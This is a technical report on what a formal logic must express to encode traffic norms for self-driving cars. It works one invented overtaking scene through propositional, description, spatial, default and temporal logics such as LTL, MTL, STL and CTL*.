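# What a formal logic must express to represent norms, actions and risks for self-driving cars

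## Why a driving system needs a logic, and what the logic must express

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes based on sensor readings. Its software has to find and follow a route, and also has to drive among people who expect everything on the road to obey certain rules, such as keeping to the speed limit and giving way where signs require it. These rules are norms, which make something obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and may come from law, ethics or custom. A formal logic is an artificial language with exact rules, in which an engineer can write norms so that a computer can work out what follows from them.

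Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with norms. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) traces its foundations to the tenth century and credits its modern symbolic form to the philosopher Georg von Wright, in 1951. The survey also distinguishes a system's norms from its mission. If a car's mission is to drive from one city to another, a norm against hitting pedestrians limits how it may do so. Norms differ from laws of nature in that agents sometimes break them. A car whose brakes have failed will run a stop sign, but the norm to stop there still holds, so a formula that only describes correct driving is not enough.

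### A van, an oncoming car and a solid line

This report applies every formalism to the same invented scene. The car is driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a road with one lane in each direction. A van blocks its lane 60 m ahead. The centre line is solid, so a norm forbids crossing it. An oncoming car, also travelling at 50 km/h, is 150 m away, and a pedestrian is standing by the van. The planner, the part of the software that picks the next manoeuvre, has three options.

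| Option | What the car does | Does it cross the solid line? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Brakes and stays behind the van | No | Ordinary braking, about 1.6 m/s² over the 60 m |
| GO | Overtakes at once at 50 km/h | Yes | The oncoming driver brakes; the pedestrian stays put |
| WAIT | Lets the oncoming car pass, then goes round the van at 15 km/h | Yes | No further car comes; the pedestrian stays put, or the car stops in time |

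GO keeps the car in the other lane from 30 m to 80 m ahead, from 2.2 s to 5.8 s after the start. The two cars approach each other at 27.8 m/s, so they would meet after 150 / 27.8 = 5.4 s, at 75 m, when the car is still 5 m short of being back in its own lane. GO therefore succeeds only if the oncoming driver brakes. If we treat both cars as points, the oncoming car must travel 10 m less by the end of the overtaking than it would at constant speed, which takes a deceleration of about 1.5 m/s² from the moment the first car pulls out. Real cars have length and real drivers need time to react, so the required deceleration is higher, but an attentive driver could still achieve it. GO may well end without contact, but that depends on the other driver.

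STOP breaks no norm, but it may leave the car behind the van for hours. Morignot and Nashashibi (2012) wanted to give automated vehicles enough reasoning ability to handle unusual but practical situations like this one, where following the traffic rules too strictly would leave the vehicle stuck.

### Formulas, models and inference

Every formal logic has a grammar that defines which strings of symbols count as sentences, or formulas. In propositional logic, the simplest kind, letters stand for whole statements. Let *p* stand for "the car passes the van", *c* for "the car crosses the solid line", and *o* for "the oncoming car has gone by before any crossing begins". Each letter is a formula. If A and B are formulas, then so are ¬A ("not A"), A ∧ B ("A and B") and A → B ("if A, then B"). Nothing else is a formula. A program can use these rules to accept *c* → *o* and reject → *c o* without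 any information about roads.

A logic also needs a definition of truth, which determines which formulas are true in a model, a mathematical representation of a situation. In propositional logic, a model assigns true or false to each letter. ¬A is true exactly when A is false, A ∧ B is true when both A and B are true, and A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. For example, *c* → *o* means that the car crosses the line only if the oncoming car has already gone by. This formula is false in the model for GO, where *c* is true and *o* is false. It is true in the model for WAIT, where both letters are true, and in the model for STOP, where *c* is false.

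Inference rests on this definition. A conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every model in which all the premises are true. Suppose an engineer writes down two premises:

- *p* → *c* (the van blocks the lane, so passing it means crossing the line);
- ¬*c* (the car does not cross the line).

The second premise rules out every model in which *c* is true, and the first rules out those in which *p* is true and *c* is false. In all the remaining models *p* is false, so ¬*p* follows, meaning that the car does not pass the van. The rule of inference that derives ¬A from A → B and ¬B gives the same result from the shape of the formulas, without a search through the models. The engineer has learned without a road test that a ban written this way keeps the car behind the van for as long as the van stands there.

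The example also shows a limit of propositional logic, which treats the ban as a fact about what the car does. If the car crosses the line anyway, the premises include both *c* and ¬*c*. No model makes both true, so by the definition above every formula follows from them. The logic therefore can't be used to work out what a car should do once it has broken a rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, describe a related defect in the logics of necessity that engineers commonly use to verify machines. Whatever is necessarily true is true, so reading "ought" as "necessarily" implies that cars always do what they ought to do.

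### What a car can use a logic for

One use of a logic is to specify what the system must do, independently of the program code. People can then derive consequences from the specification before any car is on the road. For example, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye, into a deontic logic and proved that a car could follow the rules and still facilitate an accident.

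A formula can also constrain the planner, which generates candidate manoeuvres and discards those that make the formula false. When *c* → *o* is in force, the planner discards GO before it compares travel times. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that a designer can also build an obligation into the controller's objective. They liken this to reward shaping, which means adjusting the rewards a system learns from.

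While the car drives, a separate program, the monitor, can evaluate the formula on incoming data and call for a fallback manoeuvre when the formula becomes false. If the car tries GO, the formula becomes false after 2.2 s, when the car enters the other lane with the oncoming car 90 m away. A monitor needs no access to the planner's inner workings, which matters if the planner is a neural network. Shea-Blymyer lists earlier proposals to use deontic logic for monitoring automata and for supervising an agent that learns by trial and error.

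After the drive, the formula is a standard for judging what happened. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues built a framework that checks the behaviour of automated vehicles against Queensland's overtaking rules, and they say the main difficulty is the vague terms and exceptions in those rules. *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties* (2019) introduces the Deontic Machine, a decision model meant to "control or assess" a car's behaviour.

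These uses place different demands on the language. A planner needs its answer within a fraction of a second, while an accident investigator has months but will ask what else the car could have done, and what it should have done once it was on the wrong side of the line.

### The case for stating a car's values

*Towards a Formal Ethics for Autonomous Cars* (Kulicki, Trypuz and Musielewicz, 2018) was presented at DEON 2018, a deontic logic conference in Utrecht with a special focus on "Deontic reasoning for responsible AI". The reasoning behind it is clearest in the summary of a research project that Piotr Kulicki led with researchers from Poland, Germany, the UK and China, funded by Poland's National Science Centre. The team expects a well-trained algorithm to avoid damage better than even a very good driver in most situations. In a few, some sacrifice is inevitable, for instance when the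 car must endanger either its passengers or passing pedestrians. The team does not claim to know the only right answer in such cases, but asks designers to make clear what hierarchy of values they impose on their vehicles, so that buyers, other road users and the public can accept or reject it. Its main hypothesis is that modelling cars and their surroundings in logic is a useful step towards this.

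The argument assumes that a car embodies values even if nobody has written them down. Drechsler and Lüth (2019), in *Code is Ethics*, argue that the ethics of a computer's decisions are those of its developers, mostly encoded implicitly, and that programmers and users are often unaware of this. US federal policy on automated vehicles, quoted in Samantha McDonald's slides on *Towards a Formal Ethics for Autonomous Cars*, likewise warns that programming may establish "an implicit or inherent decision rule" where nobody intended an ethical one. In the van scene, a planner that minimises travel time, with a small penalty for crossing solid lines, may well choose GO. That choice puts a few seconds of the passenger's time above the oncoming driver's safety, even though the code need not mention either person.

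A manufacturer could publish its values in English or as a table of weights, but a logical specification has the advantage that people can read it and programs can derive its consequences. Shea-Blymyer's survey of ways to get norms into a machine favours logic on this point. If a car learns norms from examples of driving, the designer cannot enforce a norm directly, has no principled way to translate between ordinary language and the training procedure, and cannot tell how a change in the data will affect the norms. Writing norms as costs and constraints in the controller lets the designer put them in directly, but the other two problems remain. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas observe that it is generally impossible to state in words what one choice of weights commits the car to, or how its behaviour changes in kind when a weight is lowered. If the norms are written in English, no program can derive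 their consequences. A logical specification reveals the values of the actual car only if somebody has checked that the car conforms to it.

A driving system also needs a logic because existing rule systems are too weak. These systems rest on ontologies, formal vocabularies that define kinds of things and the relations between them. In *Ontology of autonomous driving based on the SAE J3016 standard*, Trypuz, Kulicki and Sopek describe a set of ontologies for driver assistance: a car ontology for vehicles and their equipment, a control ontology for their actions and a map ontology for roads and intersections. Engineers add if–then rules in the Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL). McDonald gives examples that apply once a collision warning is active. At an intersection, the car stops and gives way. On a two-way lane, it moves to the left side and gives way to oncoming cars. This second rule evidently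 assumes that traffic keeps left.

In the van scene, the two-way rule gives a sensible first answer, which is to let the oncoming car through. But it does not settle whether the car may then cross the solid line, or whether the line or the blocked road matters more. It also cannot express that the car ought to have given way and did not. According to McDonald, the 2018 paper concludes that "more powerful logical tools are needed" and lists basic requirements for them. McDonald also remarks that the paper gives no priority ranking of values. That fits the project's stated aim of making hierarchies of values visible and leaving the choice among them to the public.

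### Eight requirements

The working list below comes from the wider literature on norms and driving, not from the 2018 paper.

1. *Road and road users:* the language must name the things on the road and their relations, such as which lane the van blocks and who is standing next to it.
2. *Time:* it must put events in order and measure the gaps between them, because crossing the line before the oncoming car has passed is a different matter from crossing it afterwards.
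3. *Actions and ability:* it must distinguish what will happen from what the car can do, and both from what the car ensures whatever the others do.
4. *Norms:* it must express obligation, prohibition and permission in such a way that a norm survives its own violation.
5. *Conflicts and exceptions:* it must still give a usable answer when two norms clash or when special circumstances suspend one of them.
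6. *Outcomes and risk:* it must compare the possible results of an action, including how likely each harm is and who would bear it.
7. *Virtues:* it must describe driving as cautious or considerate across many situations, which a verdict on one manoeuvre cannot do.
8. *Computability:* an algorithm must be able to evaluate the formulas, and for some uses it must do so while the car is moving.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a lane change to show why actions and norms need their own vocabulary. "The car will change lanes" may be true because the car hits a slippery patch. "The car can change lanes" may be true of a car that never does. "The car sees to it that it changes lanes" means that the car brings about the change, and "the car ought to change lanes" may be true of a car that fails to, by choice or because it is unable. No two of these statements are equivalent. In the van scene, for example,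 the car may get past the van unharmed under GO, but it does not see to it that it does, because the outcome also depends on the oncoming driver.

Adding rules for exceptions is not enough, because the car often lacks the facts that would tell it whether an exception applies. *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (2019) gives the example of a road under construction, where new signs replace the minimum and maximum speeds and the car has to update its norms. Until it has information to the contrary, the car may tentatively assume that a certain speed is permitted, but it must be able to withdraw that assumption. Ordinary inference does not allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more.

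Even the vocabulary for describing outcomes is unfinished. Trypuz and colleagues end their paper on an ontology by listing road rules, accidents and the harm accidents cause as areas that still need formal description. Virtues have received the least attention, although Musielewicz (2019), in *On the Application of Norms within Driverless Cars*, ends by adopting a form of virtue ethics as better suited to such vehicles.

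Researchers have not agreed on a logic that covers the list. Sasdelli (2023), in *A Survey on Logic-Based Approaches to the Formalisation of Legal Norms*, sorts the candidates by their underlying logic, with traffic rules in mind. Some build on propositional logic. Others build on modal logic, which adds operators such as "necessarily" or "it is obligatory that", or on predicate logic, which can refer to individual objects and to "every pedestrian". The rest use many-valued logic, which has truth values besides true and false. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) says it is difficult to determine which formalism suits norms better, and that it is equally open how legal experts, who know the rules but not the notation, should enter them.

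More expressive logics are usually harder to check by computer, which limits the choice. In propositional logic, a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows, at least by going through every model. But the number of models doubles with each letter, so three letters give eight models and thirty give more than a billion. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case for full predicate logic. Kulicki's project therefore proposed restricted variants of predicate logic, such as description logic, to represent the car's environment, and turned to deontic logic, game theory and defeasible reasoning for its conduct. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report that most deontic logics lack the algorithms and system models needed for automatic verification. They chose Dominance Act Utilitarianism, a logic by the philosopher John Horty, because it explicitly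 models necessity, ability, agency and obligation, but they had to develop the checking algorithm themselves.

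## Describing the road and the road users

In propositional logic, a single letter *c* can stand for "the car crosses the solid line", but no part of the letter refers to the car or the line. A norm for all cars and all solid lines would therefore need a separate letter for every pair. First-order logic, the standard form of predicate logic, breaks such statements into parts. It has names for individual things, predicates for their properties and relations, and variables that combine with ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is").

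With E for the car, V for the van, P for the pedestrian, and L1 and L2 for the two lanes, an engineer can describe the van scene in four sorts of statement:

- *Kinds:* Car(E), Van(V), Lane(L1), Lane(L2).
- *Properties:* Stopped(V).
- *Relations:* On(E, L1), On(V, L1), InFrontOf(V, E).
- *Roles:* Pedestrian(P).

A role differs from a kind because a person can take it on and later give it up. A van driver who gets out to unload becomes a pedestrian, and the norms that protect pedestrians apply to her only until she gets back in.

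General statements use the variables. The formula ∀x ∀y ∀l (On(x, l) ∧ On(y, l) ∧ InFrontOf(y, x) ∧ Stopped(y) → Blocked(x)) means that any vehicle behind a stopped one in the same lane is blocked. Together with the facts above, it implies Blocked(E). One car has priority over another only at a particular place, so "has priority over" is a three-place relation between two road users and an intersection.

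Some things on the road, such as pedestrian crossings, exist only by law. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022), a German paper on specifying how automated vehicles should behave, contains a rule that derives a pedestrian crossing from zebra stripes and a crossing sign, provided that both are in force. Without such a rule, the car's description of the road would include the stripes and the sign but no crossing, so the norms about pedestrian crossings would not apply to anything.

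### A restricted logic and a rule for intersections

Full first-order logic gives no guarantee of an answer, so engineers often use description logics, fragments of it that are mostly chosen so that a program, the reasoner, always reaches a correct answer, though it may take a long time. They have classes such as Lane, properties that link two individuals, such as *carries*, and the individuals themselves. In place of variables they have operators that build new classes out of old ones:

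BlockedLane ≡ Lane ⊓ ∃carries.StoppedVehicle

An ontology can define a blocked lane as a lane that carries at least one stopped vehicle. Given that L1 is a lane that carries V, and that V is a stopped vehicle, a reasoner puts L1 in the class BlockedLane. The Web Ontology Language (OWL) is the standard language for writing such ontologies.

Under this restriction, properties link only two things, so priority at an intersection needs an extra individual, an "encounter", linked to both cars and to the place. A class description also cannot, in general, require a car to be in the same lane as the vehicle ahead of it, because that means referring to one lane twice, which takes a variable. *SWRL* (Horrocks, Patel-Schneider and colleagues, 2003) therefore proposes combining OWL with if–then rules that have variables. If the combination is unrestricted, a reasoner is no longer guaranteed to reach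 an answer. Reasoners usually restore this guarantee by applying the rules only to individuals named in the data.

Zhao, Ichise and colleagues, in *Core Ontologies for Safe Autonomous Driving*, built a system of this sort for intersections without traffic lights and for narrow two-way roads. They described part of Nagoya in OWL, including 111 intersections and 330 traffic lights, and added right-of-way rules in SWRL. Where traffic from the right has priority, a rule in this style could look like this:

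Car(?a) ∧ Car(?b) ∧ Intersection(?k) ∧ approaches(?a, ?k) ∧ approaches(?b, ?k) ∧ collisionWarning(?a, ?b) ∧ comesFromRightOf(?b, ?a) → givesWayTo(?a, ?b)

Suppose that E approaches intersection K and another car, F, comes from the right.

1. The sensors measure F's position, speed and heading. A program turns the measurements into facts: Car(F), approaches(F, K), collisionWarning(E, F) and comesFromRightOf(F, E). The map and the car's own position supply the rest.
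2. The reasoner looks for individuals that fit the variables. With E for ?a, F for ?b and K for ?k, all seven conditions hold, so it adds the fact givesWayTo(E, F).
3. It also tries E and F the other way round. The data do not contain comesFromRightOf(E, F), so nothing follows.
4. The decision program queries the data, finds the new fact and sends "Give Way" to the path planner.

Zhao and colleagues report an average decision time of about 150 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2 m. The rule applies only in some countries. *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (2023) describes a system that picks the correct traffic rule based on the situation and the region.

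### Where the rule runs out

After step 2, givesWayTo(E, F) is a fact like Car(F). Suppose the road is icy and E slides into the intersection. If a program then adds that E did not give way, the data contain a contradiction, just as the premises did with *c* and ¬*c*. The engineer can remove the contradiction by renaming the property *oughtToGiveWayTo*. But the new name is only a label to the reasoner, which cannot infer that driving on is forbidden, or that E has any obligation to anyone after driving on, unless somebody writes a rule for each consequence by hand.

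*An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (Morignot and Nashashibi, 2012) uses a label of this kind in a case very close to the van scene, with an unloading truck and a continuous line. Its rule moves a car to the opposite lane if the car has stopped behind another vehicle, a car can physically cross the line between the two lanes, the opposite lane is clear, and the car's "driver emotion" is Nervous, which represents having waited long enough. If the emotion is Relaxed, the car stays where it is. In the van scene, the rule would not fire at 50 km/h but would fire after STOP and a wait, so the result is roughly WAIT.

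The rule also has the condition isIllegal(?l1, ?l2), which means that moving from one lane to the other breaks traffic law. If we delete this condition, the rule still yields every conclusion it did before. The illegality of the move therefore doesn't count against it, and the rule doesn't specify what the car should do once it is on the wrong side of the line. Morignot and Nashashibi also note that a SWRL rule cannot conclude that something is not the case. Description logic also cannot retract a conclusion, so they use the ontology to infer one step ahead, from the current motion to the next, and an update phase replaces the old facts between steps.

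### Free space ahead, then the van

An ontology can place the van in front of the car, but it has no natural way to describe the 60 m in between. Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic (UMLSL), developed at the University of Oldenburg, treats stretches of road as its basic subject matter. It has three main atoms, that is, formulas with no smaller formulas inside them:

- re(C): car C has *reserved* this stretch, which means that it occupies it;
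- cl(C): car C has *claimed* this stretch, which means that it plans to drive there, much as if it had set its turn signal;
- free: the stretch is free.

Another atom marks stretches that belong to an intersection, and ℓ stands for a stretch's length. A formula is true or false of a view, which is a limited section of road around one car at one moment. An atom such as re(C) is true only if it holds throughout the view, so it is false if C fills only part of the view.

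The chop operator ⌢ joins descriptions into longer ones. A ⌢ B is true of a view if we can cut the view at some point so that A is true of the part behind the cut and B is true of the part ahead. A second, vertical chop cuts the view between neighbouring lanes in the same way. If cl(E) is true on one lane and re(E) on the lane beside it, E is about to change lanes.

Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, added what traffic rules need beyond this. The atom ob(o) stands for a static object such as a stop sign, and ru(c) for a road user that isn't automated, such as a cyclist or a human-driven car. In their version re(c) applies only to automated cars, and a car whose driver takes over switches from re to ru. As a person drives the van, "free space ahead of the car, then the van" becomes

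re(E) ⌢ free ⌢ ru(V)

and with the distance included it is re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ = 60) ⌢ ru(V). Say the car is 4 m long and the van 6 m, and take a view of the lane from the car's rear bumper to the van's front bumper, 70 m in all. Cuts at 4 m and 64 m make the formula true. No other cuts will do: with the first cut at 3 m, for example, the middle part would include a metre of the car and would not be free. To assert that the pattern occurs somewhere in a larger view, one puts it in angle brackets, ⟨re(E) ⌢ free ⌢ ru(V)⟩.

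Many rules in the UK Highway Code require a "safe gap", which Schwammberger and Alves define as free space at least as long as the car. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where a cyclist in the intersection leaves no safe gap directly ahead of the car. This definition is too weak for overtaking. In the van scene, the opposite lane has 150 m of free space, many times the length of the car, but the two cars meet after 5.4 s under GO. For this case, Schwammberger and Alves refer readers to an earlier logic for country roads. Morignot and Nashashibi mention a test that takes speed into account, in which a lane is clear only if no vehicle is nearer than the closing speed multiplied by the time needed to overtake. Here that distance is 27.8 m/s times 5.8 s, or about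 160 m. The oncoming car is nearer, so the lane is not clear.

Pedestrians fit into the spatial logic less well. Its road network has no sidewalks, so Schwammberger and Alves treat a pedestrian who wants to cross as a static object, a point without size on each lane, comparable to a crosswalk that appears when somebody needs it. Whoever places the point has already judged what she intends, before any formula comes into play. (What road users may choose to do is a matter for a logic of action.) Their test for a pedestrian ahead is

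⟨re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ < d) ⌢ ob(Ped)⟩

where d is a safety distance. The formula requires free space all the way from the car to the pedestrian. If she is about to cross just beyond the van, the van lies between them and the formula is false. It becomes true only when the car has pulled out into the other lane, where no van separates them.

### The pedestrian hidden by the van

All these formulas depend on a correct and complete list of what is on the road, which a car's sensors do not supply. According to *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, pedestrians are hard to detect when other objects hide them, when they are far away, or when they look unlike the people in the training images, for instance because of their clothes. A detector can also misclassify an object. If it takes a pedestrian for a post, the data contain an object in the right place, but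 the rules about pedestrians are not applied to it.

Suppose the pedestrian has walked round the van and now stands at its far end, hidden from the car, so the data contain no pedestrian there. The conclusions the car may draw depend on how its logic treats missing information.

Under the closed-world assumption, which is usual in robot task planning, any statement that the program cannot derive counts as false. The assumption is often reasonable for a surveyed map, since a car with a list of a district's traffic lights can presume that there are no others. It is dangerous for the space behind a van, because if the program cannot derive that someone is there, it counts the space as empty, and the car may drive past as fast as its other rules allow. UMLSL has the same weakness if the car evaluates it only on detected objects, because *free* is then true of any stretch where no vehicle has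 been detected, whether or not a sensor has covered it.

OWL makes the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement is unknown rather than false. If the data don't settle whether somebody is behind the van, neither "somebody is behind the van" nor "nobody is behind the van" follows, and a rule that requires the space to be empty will never fire. Morignot and Nashashibi encountered this problem with a rule that requires the opposite lane to be clear. They write that description logic cannot express "there is no vehicle on this lane", which is too strong, as OWL can define the class of lanes that carry no vehicle. However, a reasoner will put a lane in this class only if it can prove that the lane is empty, and a list of detected vehicles is not enough to prove that. They therefore keep a list of the lanes that are currently clear and leave it to "another mechanism" to update it.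 A program outside the logic thus makes the closed-world assumption that a lane with no known vehicle is empty.

*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) does not regard the open-world assumption as a direct limitation. According to the paper, a reasoner can check the modelled knowledge for consistency, while the development process has to ensure that it is complete. This is reasonable at design time, when developers write the scenarios themselves and know where everyone is. They can also test scenarios in which people may be hidden. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* derives its concepts from a scenario in which the car can see where pedestrians step onto the crossing, and its evaluation includes one in which the car cannot. But no development process can establish whether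 someone is behind a particular van while the car is driving.

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter developed, lies between the two assumptions. A default has three parts, written π : ρ / χ. If π is established and ρ is consistent with everything else the car accepts, the car may conclude χ, and it withdraws χ when new information rules ρ out. Two defaults suggest themselves for a space that the car cannot see:

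- Hidden(s) : Empty(s) / Empty(s), which treats a hidden space as empty until there is evidence of somebody in it;
- Hidden(s) : ¬Empty(s) / ¬Empty(s), which treats it as occupied until there is evidence that it is empty.

Writing down both produces two extensions, which are sets of conclusions that are each consistent but contradict one another. *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* uses the "credulous" definition, on which a conclusion follows if it belongs to at least one extension, so "empty" and "not empty" both follow. If we accept only what belongs to every extension, neither follows, and the car gets the open-world answer again.

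So the engineer has to choose, because the logic doesn't determine which default to use. The first default repeats the closed-world mistake, but the car corrects it once the pedestrian comes into view, which may be too late. The second is safer, but if the car stops to give way to an assumed pedestrian who isn't there, it will wait for as long as the van blocks its view.

WAIT avoids both errors by treating the space as possibly occupied. The car edges out far enough to see past the van, slowly enough that it can stop. If it brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second's delay, it needs about 3.5 m to stop from 15 km/h and 23 m from 50 km/h. To state this as a norm, the language must distinguish a stretch the car has seen to be free from one where it has merely detected nothing. Neither *free* nor "clear" makes that distinction.

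## Time: when a rule applies and for how long

WAIT and GO contain many of the same events in a different order. Neither a description of the road at a single moment nor an unordered list of all the events is enough to distinguish them.

The propositional formula *c* → *o* separated them only because the letter *o* contained the words "before any crossing begins". *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) calls this a workaround. Propositional logic and ontologies have no direct way to relate times, so engineers put the timing inside letters or predicates, where rules of inference cannot use it. Temporal logics express timing with operators instead.

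### Order without durations

The models of Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) are traces, which are sequences of moments, each with a list of the letters that are true at it. LTL keeps the operators of propositional logic and adds four:

- X A ("next"): A is true at the next moment.
- F A ("eventually"): A is true now or at some later moment.
- G A ("always"): A is true now and at every later moment.
- A U B ("until"): B is true now or at some later moment, and A is true at every moment before that.

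Three letters are enough for the van scene. Let *out* be true while any part of the car is in the other lane, *gone* once the oncoming car has gone by, and *past* only at the moment when the car clears the far end of the van. The condition that separates WAIT from GO is then

¬*out* U *gone*

The formula is true of WAIT and false of GO. "Until" also requires its second part to come true at some point. If the oncoming driver turns into a driveway, *gone* never becomes true, and the formula is false even of a car that stays behind the van the whole time. An engineer who only wants the ban has to write (¬*out* U *gone*) ∨ G ¬*out*, where ∨ means "or".

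The operator suits rules that have a natural end. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, give the example that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the sidewalk. It also suits manoeuvres that consist of stages. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe passing on the right as

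*behind* ∧ X(*behind* U (*right* U *inFront*))

A car passes another vehicle on the right when it starts behind that vehicle, stays behind until it is to the vehicle's right, and then stays to the right until it is in front. A single snapshot can't show this, because a car to the right of another may be passing it, falling back or keeping level.

Now take a rule with a deadline: after crossing the line, the car must return within five seconds of passing the van. The closest LTL formula is

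G(*out* ∧ *past* → F ¬*out*)

The formula requires the car to leave the other lane at some moment after it clears the van. It omits the five-second limit, so a car that stays there for eight minutes still satisfies it, provided that it eventually returns. A monitor that runs during the drive can never report a violation, because the car may still return later. If the sensors deliver 25 readings a second, an engineer can imitate the deadline with 125 nested "next" operators, but the same formula sets a different deadline if the sampling rate changes.

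### Time limits

Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) attaches an interval to each operator. F[0,5] A is true if A is true at some moment within the next five seconds, and G[0,5] A if A is true throughout them. The rule becomes

G(*out* ∧ *past* → F[0,5] ¬*out*)

If we again treat the car as a point, it clears the 6 m van 66 m from its starting position and is back in its own lane at 80 m. If the car returns at the same place in both manoeuvres, those 14 m take 1.0 s under GO and 3.4 s under WAIT, so both satisfy the formula. The car that stays out for eight seconds violates it, and a monitor can report the violation after five seconds. GO satisfies the formula because the rule only concerns the return, so another formula, ¬*out* U *gone*, has to exclude GO.

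Traffic rules often depend on what has just happened, so versions of MTL for driving also have operators for the past. O[0,3] A ("once") is true if A was true at some moment in the last three seconds, and P A ("previously") if A was true at the moment before. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, need both for the German rule on following distance:

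G(*sameLane* ∧ *inFront* ∧ ¬O[0,3](*cutIn* ∧ P ¬*cutIn*) → *safeDistance*)

The part *cutIn* ∧ P ¬*cutIn* is true only at the moment another vehicle starts to cut in. If that happens ten seconds into the drive, the premise is false until second 13, so the car may be closer than the safe distance for three seconds. After that, it must have restored the gap. Without the exception, the other vehicle's manoeuvre would make the car break the rule. If the exception had no three-second limit, a single cut-in would excuse the car from keeping its distance to that vehicle for the rest of the drive.

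The rule for stop signs shows the same loss. Maierhofer and colleagues require a car that passes the stop line to have stood still in front of it for three seconds at some earlier moment. In simplified form:

G(*passingStopLine* → O G[0,3](*atStopLine* ∧ *standstill*))

If we delete the G and its interval, a halt of a tenth of a second is enough. This mistake is easy to make. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) uses a language model to translate rules into MTL, and one of its examples is that a car should signal for *t* seconds before it overtakes. By the paper's own definition of the operators, its formula for this sentence only requires the signal to be on at some moment in the last *t* seconds, so one flash of the indicator satisfies it.

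### How far a car is from the limit

In MTL, *safeDistance* is still a letter that is either true or false. A program outside the logic measures the gap, compares it with a threshold and passes on the verdict. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) brings the measurement into the formula. Its models are signals, which are quantities that vary over time, such as speed or distance, and its basic formulas have the form f(x(t)) ≥ 0, where f computes a number from the signals at time t. If y(t) is the distance in metres from the centre line to the car's left side, negative when the car is over the line, the rule for the van becomes

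G(y(t) < 0 ∧ *past* → F[0,5] y(t) ≥ 0)

A formula of this kind has a truth value and also a degree of satisfaction, its robustness. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark whose rules are in STL, defines robustness step by step along the grammar, as is usual:

- The robustness of f(x(t)) ≥ 0 is the number f(x(t)) itself.
- ¬A has the robustness of A with the sign reversed.
- A ∧ B has the smaller of the two values.
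- G A has the smallest value that A takes in the interval, and F A the largest.

Suppose that after the van the car follows a lorry, and a rule requires a gap of at least 35 m, so the formula is G(d(t) − 35 ≥ 0). Successive measurements give gaps of 41, 36, 32 and 38 m. The basic formula has the values 6, 1, −3 and 3, and G takes the smallest, so the robustness is −3 m. It is negative because the car broke the rule, and a gap 3 m larger throughout would just have satisfied it. In the rule for the van, the robustness depends on how far the car gets back into its own lane within the five seconds. It is 0.4 m if the car's left side is 0.4 m inside the lane at best, and −0.2 m if that side is still 0.2 m over the line at best.

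Mehdipour and colleagues find that STL is the preferred logic for rules of the road, and they count this number among its main advantages. A planner can maximise it, which turns the search for a lawful trajectory into an optimisation problem. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, consider it useful for laws that require a "sufficient" distance, because it provides a margin where a yes-or-no verdict would be arbitrary. Someone must still choose the 35 m threshold from which that margin is measured.

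The number also doesn't reflect duration. Because G keeps only the worst moment, a car that falls to 32 m for an instant scores the same as one that stays there for ten minutes. A Munich thesis, *Evaluation of The Recorded Trajectories in the Greater Munich Area*, uses a weighted mean of robustness instead. It found good compliance with speed and lane rules on one street and more variation on another, which has heavier traffic and tram lines. Combining a distance rule and a speed rule in one formula creates a second problem. The smaller of −3 m and 2 m/s has no clear meaning until the engineer puts both on a common scale, and the choice of scale determines which violation counts as worse.

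Some driving rules concern the car's perception, and researchers have extended STL further to express them. Mehdipour and colleagues describe Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which can express the requirement that if the detector classifies an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must still do so with a probability above 0.6 in the next five frames. A detector that labels the same object a pedestrian in one frame and a post in the next would violate a requirement of this kind.

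### The tree of histories

LTL, MTL and STL all evaluate one course of events at a time. That is enough after a drive, when only one course of events has taken place, but a planner faces several possible ones. If the car chooses GO, the oncoming driver may or may not brake, and the pedestrian may stay by the van or step out, which gives four possible continuations. STOP and WAIT have their own continuations. Together they form a tree that branches wherever events could go more than one way, and each complete branch is a history.

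The branching logic CTL* adds two operators to those of LTL. A φ is true at a moment if φ is true on every history that runs through it, and E φ if φ is true on at least one. (In front of a formula, A is now this operator and no longer a placeholder.) The rule for the van becomes

A G(*out* ∧ *past* → F ¬*out*)

This formula covers everything the car could do from now on, whereas the LTL version covered a single drive. Like the LTL version, it leaves out the five seconds, because CTL* orders moments without measuring the time between them. Timed extensions of branching logics exist, and engineers also use workarounds. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitoring system that estimates the probability of a coming violation, translates traffic laws from STL into CTL, a restricted form of CTL*. One of these laws requires a car to start within 100 time units of a green light if there is no obstacle, and *ProbGuard*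 adds an auxiliary monitor for it.

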